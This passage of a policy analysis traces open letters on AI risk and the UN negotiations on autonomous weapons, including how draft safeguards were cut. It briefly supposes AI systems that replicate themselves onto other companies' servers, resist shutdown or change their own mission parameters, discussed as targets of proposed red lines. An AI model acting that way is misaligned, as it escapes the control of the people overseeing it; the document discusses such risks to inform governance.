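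The signatories were less united than either side's argument implied. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories as part of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Thirty-seven contributed, and 21 gave interviews. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

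The signatories sampled wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and their own worries included misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power. Many therefore shared concerns with the letter's critics. The sample was small and over-represented people at MIT and people willing to talk, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of all signatories thought this way. But it does show that a signature on a letter about losing control of AI is poor evidence that the signer fears extinction.

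The letter leaked onto social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed it. FLI then tightened its checks.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, avoided disputes over wording by publishing a single sentence. It called for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

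The sentence proposed no rule or institution, so a company head who wanted light regulation could sign beside a scientist who wanted a ban. The centre added in its press release that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, urged governments and industry to also confront the threat to human existence while they dealt with immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use. But the signatories had endorsed only the one sentence.

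The prominence of company heads worried groups that wanted to regulate those companies. In *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others objected to treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI's risks. They wrote that this would further concentrate power in the industry and shut out the people AI affects.

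More than 100 organisations and individuals made the same objection in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over AI, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

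The signatories called the summit a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. Meanwhile, employers were firing people by algorithm, lenders were profiling applicants by postcode, and police were using discredited software to predict crime. Amnesty International raised this concern most directly in *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), warning that talk of existential threats must not set the summit's agenda "at the expense of" people whose rights AI was already harming.

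A summit has a limited number of seats and hours, so one subject could have displaced the other. The signatories believed this was happening, but their letter does not prove it. They also wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". FLI had used much the same reasoning when it told effective altruists that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing AGI.

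The critics gave examples of harm by employers, lenders and police, but none from war. Amnesty's seat on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots links this dispute to the humanitarian campaign. Apart from this link, the letters of 2023 are evidence of rivalry between people worried about extinction and people worried about work, bias and surveillance. They provide little evidence about whether campaigners for the laws of war felt crowded out.

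Amnesty's complaint had changed by February 2026, when it criticised another AI summit, in New Delhi. In *Global/India* (2026), its senior director Erika Guevara Rosas accused world leaders of praising India's technology while overlooking the state's authoritarian use of it. This time, national prestige and commerce were competing with Amnesty's concerns for attention.

### Letters that combine present and future harms

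FLI had tried to answer the charge of neglect before the Bletchley letter appeared. On 25 October 2023, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth-led group, published *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter to eight members of the US Congress. They rejected the "false choice" between documented harms and potentially catastrophic ones, and wrote that AI governance was "not zero-sum".

They proposed a federal licensing system with several tiers. It would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. A frontier model would need a licence because of its capabilities, and a program that rejects job applicants might need one because of how employers use it. One law could then address both camps' complaints, although legislators would still have to decide how many inspectors to assign to each.

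The next joint letter, from The Elders and FLI in February 2024, was much wider and vaguer. The signatories asked world leaders for "long-view leadership" on the climate and nature crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. They defined this as determination to resolve problems instead of just managing them, decisions based on evidence, and the humility to listen (Duncan, 2024, *Former world leaders call for long-view leadership on threats to humanity*). Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, signed with more than 130 other politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs and investors. *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* now has 2,672 signatures.

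The open letter from The Elders (2024) begins with threats to all humanity, then turns to harm people had already suffered, including a pandemic that killed millions. This connects present and future harm more naturally than most AI letters do, because the worst possible pandemic would be the same kind of event as the last one. But AI was only one of the letter's four subjects, and a signatory might have cared mainly about the climate.

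The Elders later brought the quarrel's two sides together in a separate declaration solely about AI. The Elders and their co-signatories wrote that "AI safety must be broadened" to include social, political and economic effects. Agreeing on what the term should cover is easier than agreeing on what to regulate first. The signatories include Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, Alondra Nelson, who had joined AI Now's statement against relying on industry experts, and Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects.

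FLI's Statement on Superintelligence (2025) demanded more than the pause letter. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. They would lift the ban only with broad scientific consensus that such AI was safe and controllable, and with strong public support. FLI counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

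CyberScoop reported that the harms named included unemployment, threats to national security, extinction, and loss of human control and dignity. The campaign against autonomous weapons also often uses the word "dignity", but it means the dignity of people whom a machine selects and kills. The early signatories included Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. CBS News described the choice of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's supporters. FLI was seeking support from across American politics, where present-harms campaigners and humanitarian lawyers are only two of many possible allies.

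A coalition of unions, faith groups, conservatives and progressives wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence, an off-switch for powerful systems, protection of children from manipulative chatbots, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain harms. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen endorsed the declaration.

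The declaration is the best evidence among these letters that the quarrel of 2023 has eased. The AFL-CIO had signed the Bletchley letter against a focus on existential risk. Less than three years later, its Tech Institute endorsed the declaration, whose first section includes a ban on superintelligence. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, also endorsed it, as did Vardi, who had disagreed with nearly all of the pause letter.

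FLI also moved towards its former critics. In early 2026 it launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million aimed at Americans who already feel AI's effects, and agreed to help Florida's government collect reports of harm from companion chatbots. An organisation that cared only about extinction would have had little reason to do either, except to win allies.

Signatories can still disagree about some of the declaration's 33 principles. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but added a note saying that some provisions on liability and competition needed elaboration. Most signatories added no such note, so readers can't tell which principles they would give up in a negotiation.

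The declaration barely mentions war. It calls for "meaningful human control" and for victims to be able to find out who is responsible when AI causes harm, two demands familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. But the only weapons it mentions are weapons of mass destruction, which it says nobody should design an AI system to control. It does not mention drones that select and kill one person at a time. The ICRC, Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots did not endorse it. FLI had settled its differences with unions and consumer groups without needing a common position on humanitarian law.

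Much of the overlap between the letters comes from a few people. TIME notes that Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell had all signed FLI's letter against autonomous weapons years before they warned of extinction. Bengio also signed the pause letter, The Elders' declaration, the Statement on Superintelligence, the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Adding up signatures across the letters would exaggerate the size of the coalition, because many come from the same scientists.

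Fewer people from humanitarian disarmament have signed letters about advanced AI. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief and a member of The Elders, signed the Red Lines call. Both signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit any organisation to spending money or staff time.

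### Testing the Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a Berkeley research centre founded by Russell organised it. Their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The individuals included former heads of state, economists, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

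The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines (things that nobody may do with AI or allow AI to do) with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They warned of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment, human rights violations and a future in which people struggle to keep control. Of these letters, this one had the best chance of attracting both camps.

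The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists more than 90 organisations as signatories, but not leading humanitarian and human rights organisations such as the ICRC, Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots. Many of those listed work on AI safety, including PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. But Peace Movement Aotearoa, from New Zealand, also signed, as did Connected by Data, which had coordinated the Bletchley letter two years earlier.

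The four groups may be absent because they were not invited, avoid joint letters, or prefer their own wording. FLI is also missing from the list of organisations, although Max Tegmark signed as its president and FLI plainly supports international limits on AI, so a group's absence is weak evidence that it rejected the letter. Still, the organisers could not claim the four groups' endorsement when they approached governments.

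The organisers' FAQ includes autonomous weapons among ten examples of possible red lines, but the text that people signed does not mention them. One example would prohibit weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". Others address loss of control and would prohibit AI systems that replicate themselves without authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing meaningful control. The organisers say that they don't endorse any specific red line and that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views.

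Such wording can hide a lot of disagreement, for example over the drone that hunts for trucks along forty kilometres of road. A humanitarian campaigner would say that the weapons red line forbids it, because the commander never sees the truck before the drone destroys it. A defence ministry could reply that the drone was under meaningful control and a known person was accountable, because the commander chose the road, the target profile and the six-hour limit, and signed the order. Both could have signed the call in good faith. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature would resolve this disagreement.

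The shutdown rule gives a different result. If the drone has no radio link, nobody can stop it after launch, so it would probably break the rule whatever its target. Adding a link would satisfy the rule, but the drone could still kill the family in the truck if nobody noticed the mistake in the last few seconds. A rule written with runaway AI in mind would therefore cover some autonomous weapons but not the defect that most concerns humanitarian lawyers. An AI model that copied itself onto other companies' servers would break the rule on self-replication even if no weapon was involved.

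The organisers see more agreement than this. They held six workshops in five countries in the six months after the launch, and say the same six dangers, including autonomous weapons and loss of control, came up independently at each. But the organisers had already published examples that covered most of these dangers, and they ran or joined the workshops themselves, so the participants' choices may not have been very independent.

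Some human rights groups have taken up the demand in their own terms. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society organisations, published a sympathetic interview about the call, *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for prohibiting AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights, and bases its case on dignity and agency. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, combined the two framings. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and warned of existential risk. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) adds that he wanted independent verification and common safety limits. These statements are better signs of alliance than more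 signatures would be, because each speaker had to make and defend the argument.

Governments have not met the demand, and by early December 2026 they had less than four weeks left. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, refine them in Geneva in July, and finish the year with a UN resolution or a ministerial statement opening the way to a treaty. Governments came closest in September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Much like the signatories' own letter, this was a call for rules and was not binding.

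The same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI's risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) does not report him asking for prohibitions. Even if governments keep to his timetable, they will finish almost eleven months after the signatories' deadline, and may produce a risk assessment system with no red lines.

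## The negotiating record on autonomous weapons

Governments drafting rules on autonomous weapons have to agree on the wording, whereas the organisers of an open letter can choose the wording and then look for people who accept it. The governments' successive drafts show what they gave up to reach agreement. If one camp had gained at the other's expense, later drafts should keep its demands and drop the other's.

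### How one state can stop the rest

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties. States have added five protocols to it, each on a particular kind of weapon, and many supporters of rules on autonomous weapons want a sixth. The parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

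Under consensus, a government can block a proposal until the others persuade it to agree, without having to win any of them over as it would under majority voting. Refusal is most powerful in the last hours of a meeting, when the majority must choose between a weaker text and no text.

A proposal needs consensus twice, first in the GGE, which drafts the text, and then among the treaty's parties, who decide what to do with the draft. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could edit the same text. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings from 2024 to 2026. He described the process at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review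 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, was made by speech recognition, and some delegates spoke through interpreters, so single words in such transcripts may be wrong.

Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, note that many states may see consensus as an advantage, and that rules would have limited effect if the large military powers rejected them. The group is also one of the few places where those powers still discuss arms control.

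### Two appeals, three years apart

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by 2026. They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, with four months left. By then, in a passage the ICRC quotes, they were asking states only to "decide to move to negotiate" at the Review Conference in November.

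The 2023 appeal included several of the catastrophic risk camp's concerns. UN News reported that Guterres and Spoljaric warned that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for war and inadvertently escalate violence. They wanted to prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects, such as those controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". The description is loose, because engineers often stop training a model before anyone uses it. But people who worry about losing control of advanced AI also fear that its makers cannot foresee what it will do.

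Both appeals also relied on the authority of scientists. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that Guterres and Spoljaric said in 2026 that the scientists and engineers developing the systems had themselves raised the alarm. Letters that FLI helped organise had made such warnings prominent, so the humanitarian camp could use publicity that the other camp had helped create. However, no government attributed its position to the scientists' warnings.

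### From the rolling text to the September report

In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as talks went on. Under the December 2025 version (CCW GGE on LAWS, *Rolling Text*, 2025), states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but could keep a minimum number to train their forces and develop countermeasures. This version also limited targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships.

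The draft report that in den Bosch circulated in July 2026 no longer included the limit on targets. The ICRC wanted the limit back, along with a ban on weapons that target people, but still considered the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It said delegates had to keep several elements, including testing in realistic conditions, detailed measures for human control, and requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. At the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that anything less would undo their progress.

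On 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch presented a revised draft without the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. He explained in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore left the subject for later negotiations.

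Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the draft the minimum it needed and warned that further cuts could cause the whole package to fail. The American delegate saw the remaining work as "a technical exercise" in stating the law accurately, while the Russian delegate wanted more fine-tuning.

The United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions, according to two diplomatic sources cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Two diplomats also said that Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support. The Washington Post later reported, citing anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had intensively revised the text in the final 15 hours. They removed wording that required the weapons to be "predictable and reliable", according to *US and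 Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), which summarises the Post's report. They also forced out a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026).

On the Friday evening, in den Bosch proposed that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. They adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch, delegates had removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and had narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL.

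The evidence for who did this is fairly good. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states responsible. Austria, which took part in the talks, said on the record that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but it did not name the delegations.

Delegates also changed the wording on control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the draft of November 2024 included a ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By September 2026 the Turkish and American delegates both referred to "control and human judgment". "Human" describes both control and judgement in the older phrase but may describe only judgement in the newer one, so a defence ministry could argue that limits programmed into the weapon count as control. Turkey stated for the record that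 the words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless interprets the final report as affirming that human control is necessary.

Delegates did agree for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. United Nations transcripts show In den Bosch explaining that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon that decides which members of a class of targets to attack, even if people chose the class, so it would cover the truck-hunting drone. A weapon may fall outside the definition if people choose the particular enemy formation it attacks.

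### What each deletion costs

Without references to design and development, the text concentrates on use. A rule about use binds the commander who launches the drone, and covering design as well could extend it to the engineer who wrote the target profile years earlier. Without that coverage, the humanitarian camp loses a way to reach people whom courts already struggle to hold responsible. The catastrophic risk camp loses more, because most of what it asks of governments concerns systems that companies are still developing. FLI had also hoped that rival powers would get practice in restraining a race, but rules that apply only once a weapon exists provide little of it.

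Predictability and reliability matter to both camps. A weapon is predictable if people can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it consistently does what it should. A drone that always mistakes buses for troop carriers is predictable but unreliable. Predictability matters to the humanitarian camp because a commander cannot judge an unpredictable drone's possible strikes in advance, and to the catastrophic-risk camp because unpredictable machines on opposing sides are more likely to start a war by accident.

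Some protections remain despite these losses. Armies still may not use weapons whose effects they cannot limit as IHL requires, because that ban predates the talks. In den Bosch also said the measures in the final report rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. But the July draft would have given engineers and lawyers more specific properties to test.

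Explainability means that people can find out why a system chose a target. Traceability means that they can reconstruct which data, commands and people led to the strike. If the drone kills a family, investigators need both in order to establish whether the profile, the sensor or the commander was at fault, so removing the two requirements makes the accountability gap harder to close. The catastrophic risk camp also needs such investigations, because engineers who cannot explain a small failure have little reason to believe they have prevented a large one. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms in this paragraph were agreed in IHL or that states interpreted them the same way.

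The deletion of ethics from the text hurts the humanitarian camp most, because a purely legal text cannot accommodate the camp's objection to machines holding power over life and death. FLI shares that objection but has given it less weight.

Narrowing the scope to IHL excludes a different concern of each camp. IHL applies only in armed conflict, so humanitarian campaigners lose a basis for limiting autonomous weapons used by police and border guards, whose use of force is regulated by human rights law. The catastrophic risk camp loses a basis for addressing how wars start. Suppose that during a border crisis one army's drone misreads a signal and destroys the other army's radar. The ICRC considers military radars military objectives by nature, so even its strictest rule on targets would allow the attack. The disaster would be the war that follows, but IHL does not govern when states may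 use force, which is the subject of a separate body of law.

France identified another gap directly relevant to loss of control. It told the preparatory meeting that the report lacked limits on a system changing its own mission parameters and provisions for reviewing weapons after modifications. An army could approve a drone that hunts tanks, then install new software that makes it behave differently from the version its lawyers examined.

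Neither camp protected its own demands by giving up the other's. The humanitarian camp lost the limit on targets and the reference to ethics, the catastrophic risk camp lost most of what made the text relevant to development, and both lost the technical requirements.

### The reasons governments gave

At the preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate saw no "convincing arguments for the need to introduce any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". Russia considers international humanitarian law fully applicable to weapons that use AI and expects autonomous weapons to bring big advantages in complying with it. The delegate accepted that people must control the weapons but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods of such control".

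The American delegate praised the report and asked for more time, which the United States wanted the group to spend "further elaborating and clarifying how IHL rules apply". The United States also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. Le Poidevin reports that the American position had hardened over six months, and that the United States preferred something like guidelines to a treaty because IHL already governs warfare.

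The two American positions are in some tension. If governments need several more years to work out how existing law applies, treaty supporters can reasonably argue that the law is unclear. The United States would presumably answer that states can clarify existing rules without adding new ones. Turkey prefers that option, and opposed any use of the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. India warned against stigmatising new technologies and noted that states live in "different security realities".

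Austria argued that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". It wanted a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", partly because conflicting national interpretations could undermine the law. South Africa also wanted negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW. Switzerland was willing to combine binding rules with political commitments.

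Panama questioned the value of repeating ten years of discussion. If states renewed a similar mandate, it wanted no more than five days of meetings. It was also interested in Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol.

The Russian and American delegates mainly argued that existing law is sufficient, which they could have argued even if nobody had ever signed a letter about extinction. Neither argued that governments should deal with frontier AI first, or that talks about extinction made the talks on autonomous weapons unnecessary.

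### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

More than a year earlier, Article 36's director, Richard Moyes, had foreseen two ways the Review Conference could fail. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (Moyes, 2025), he thought it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or others would either veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

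The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Campaigners have no vote in the CCW, and limits on observers could make it harder for either camp to follow the talks.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the best account of what happened to their proposal. The account may be biased, because Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants such rules, and it may be incomplete, because delegates did much of the bargaining behind closed doors. But other reports confirm the outcome it describes.

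| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
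| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the majority had already given up a guaranteed treaty by accepting the word "instrument", which can mean a non-binding document. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase is similar to the full title of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Without the disputed words, states could fulfil the new mandate by producing a guide to existing law.

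The change of verb matters less than it may seem. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the GGE will work in 2027 and 2028 without knowing whether it is writing a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The states put off that decision until the drafting ends, when each of them will again have a veto. By contrast, the committee that the UN General Assembly set up in 2019 to elaborate a convention on cybercrime knew it was drafting a convention, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024.

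### Counting the supporters

Campaigners point to a large majority for binding rules, but the published totals measure different things. Moyes names the 42 states that declared the draft ready for negotiations in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026) later counted states that had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text. The campaign also counts broader support for a binding instrument, and that figure appears in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It published another count halfway through the Review Conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

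| Date | States | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42, including 3 observers | Joined a statement that the draft was ready for negotiations | Moyes |
| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 parties | Said they were ready to negotiate from the draft | Stop Killer Robots |
| September 2026 | 76, including 70 parties | Supported moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch, partly from the campaign's count |
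| 16 November 2026 | 130 | Support a binding instrument | Edwards, from the campaign's count |
| Middle of the Review Conference | 98 | Support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one | Jurist, from the campaign's count |

The larger figure, 130, exceeds the CCW's 128 parties, so it must include states outside the convention. The smaller figure, 98, was a count of positions at the conference, where some of those states may not have spoken. The drop therefore does not mean that 32 governments changed their minds within a week.

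The first three rows are easier to compare, and they suggest growing support for negotiations. The 70 parties in September made up 55 per cent of the CCW's membership, and about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, according to the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen. Most of these totals come from an organisation that wants the treaty, though readers can check the names on Moyes's list. A perfect count would still have changed little in November, because one determined opponent was enough to block agreement.

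### Reactions and responsibility

The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate". Van Rooijen said that armies were already using the technology, including AI that helps with targeting, and that delay put "civilians and humanity at risk". FLI's Max Tegmark blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". He told the Associated Press that states were content to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

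The three organisations wanted the same thing and were disappointed for much the same reason. Tegmark's quoted remarks are about atrocities and delay, and do not mention AGI or extinction. Van Rooijen's phrase about humanity could have appeared in one of FLI's letters. Their agreement is good evidence that they shared a demand, but weaker evidence that they worked together. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the side events at the GGE's two sessions that year. It lists three organised by Stop Killer Robots, including one on humanitarian and rights concerns that the talks had not addressed. It lists none organised by FLI, although FLI may have lobbied delegates in other ways.

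Some officials were less disappointed. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. SIPRI's Alexander Blanchard had described this division before the conference in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. He wrote that some policymakers think modest rules use up the chance for strong ones, while others expect even non-binding guidance to influence behaviour and prepare the way for law. Readers of the effective altruists' forum had argued over much the same question, whether a weapons treaty would help or hinder later rules on AGI.

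Human Rights Watch took the gradual approach in September. Before the deletions, it had said that anything weaker than the draft would undo years of progress, but afterwards it called the weakened text "a sufficient foundation" for negotiations. Treaty supporters gave up requirements that the catastrophic risk camp also valued, but they did so under pressure from two governments and lost their own demands as well. They also tried to recover some of those requirements. According to Edwards, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called in November for a ban on systems whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

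The strongest argument that one camp crowds out the other concerns the negotiating forum. The CCW is a humanitarian law treaty, and SIPRI's researchers report complaints that the group's focus on IHL leaves too little room for ethics, human rights, escalation and strategic stability. They add that covering more subjects would take more time or make the discussions shallower. The group had ten days of formal meetings a year, so discussing accidental war would have left less time for distinction or human control.

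The legal focus also gave opponents an argument for cutting the text. If the text is meant to state IHL accurately, delegates can justify removing explainability or ethics because neither is an established rule of IHL. But the ICRC had asked for a text that went beyond existing law, and the cuts also removed subjects that human rights campaigners wanted. The governments that insisted on the narrower text would probably want the same limits in any other forum, although in the General Assembly each would have one vote and no veto.

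## Votes and speeches at the United Nations

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are recommendations that governments can ignore. Members vote on a disarmament resolution in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, and again some weeks later in the plenary, the Assembly's formal meeting. The UN records who voted against or abstained, so researchers can check whether the governments that back rules on autonomous weapons also back measures against catastrophe.

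### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The plenary results for 2023 and 2024 come from Human Rights Watch (2024), and those for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Each cell gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

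| Year | Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

Support for the resolution has hardly changed. Among states that voted in the plenary, 91 per cent were in favour in 2023, 90 per cent in 2024 and 93 per cent in 2025. The number of votes in favour fell in the committee and rose in the plenary, but both trends owe a lot to attendance. In 2023, ten fewer states voted in the plenary than in the committee, which accounts for most of the twelve votes the resolution lost between the two.

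Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the result for 2026. The campaign's headline numbers in 2024 and 2025 were committee results, so this one probably is too. If so, support grew by seven states from the year before. Whichever vote it was, more than four-fifths of the UN's members supported the resolution in the same autumn that two governments kept the word "negotiate" out of the CCW's new mandate.

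These majorities are large partly because the sponsors asked for little. In 2024 the Assembly agreed to hold informal consultations in New York. According to Human Rights Watch, vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States, kept it from ordering treaty negotiations. The United States then voted for the resolution. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that Austria's disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, regretted that the final text provided for only two days of talks and did not focus more explicitly on new rules.

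The 2025 resolution was weaker still. Although 96 states attended the two days of talks that May, the sponsors did not ask for more, and the Assembly merely encouraged governments to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this "a modest approach" and said the campaign was extremely disappointed. A vote for any of these resolutions is therefore good evidence that a government wants to keep talking about autonomous weapons, but not that it would sign a treaty.

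The wording is more interesting than the vote totals because it combines the two framings. In a single sentence, states expressed concern about humanitarian crises and about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war, escalation, and weapons reaching armed groups. FLI had given effective altruists nearly the same list of dangers. The Geneva talks have little room for these subjects.

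Human Rights Watch, a founder of the humanitarian campaign, argued for moving to the Assembly partly because that forum could consider ethics, human rights law, proliferation, arms races and the effects on global security, all of which it thought governments had overlooked. The catastrophic risk camp could also use the agenda time it was asking for. The two camps got two days, which is not much for seven or eight large subjects. If diplomats had received a longer mandate, they might have had to decide which subject to discuss first.

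### Who changed sides

Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against in both 2024 and 2025. Israel abstained in 2024 and voted against in 2025. Burundi and the United States also joined the opponents in 2025, and Argentina began to abstain. The 2024 votes are from Human Rights Watch, and the 2025 votes are from the UN's summary of the plenary vote.

More states moved in the other direction. Besides Israel, eight of the fifteen states that abstained in 2024 stopped abstaining a year later: Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Syria and Ukraine. None of these eight voted against, so each either voted in favour or stayed away. India's change is the most notable because it had voted against the first resolution in 2023. The milder text, which called for waiting until the experts in Geneva had finished, may have made it easier for these governments to stop abstaining.

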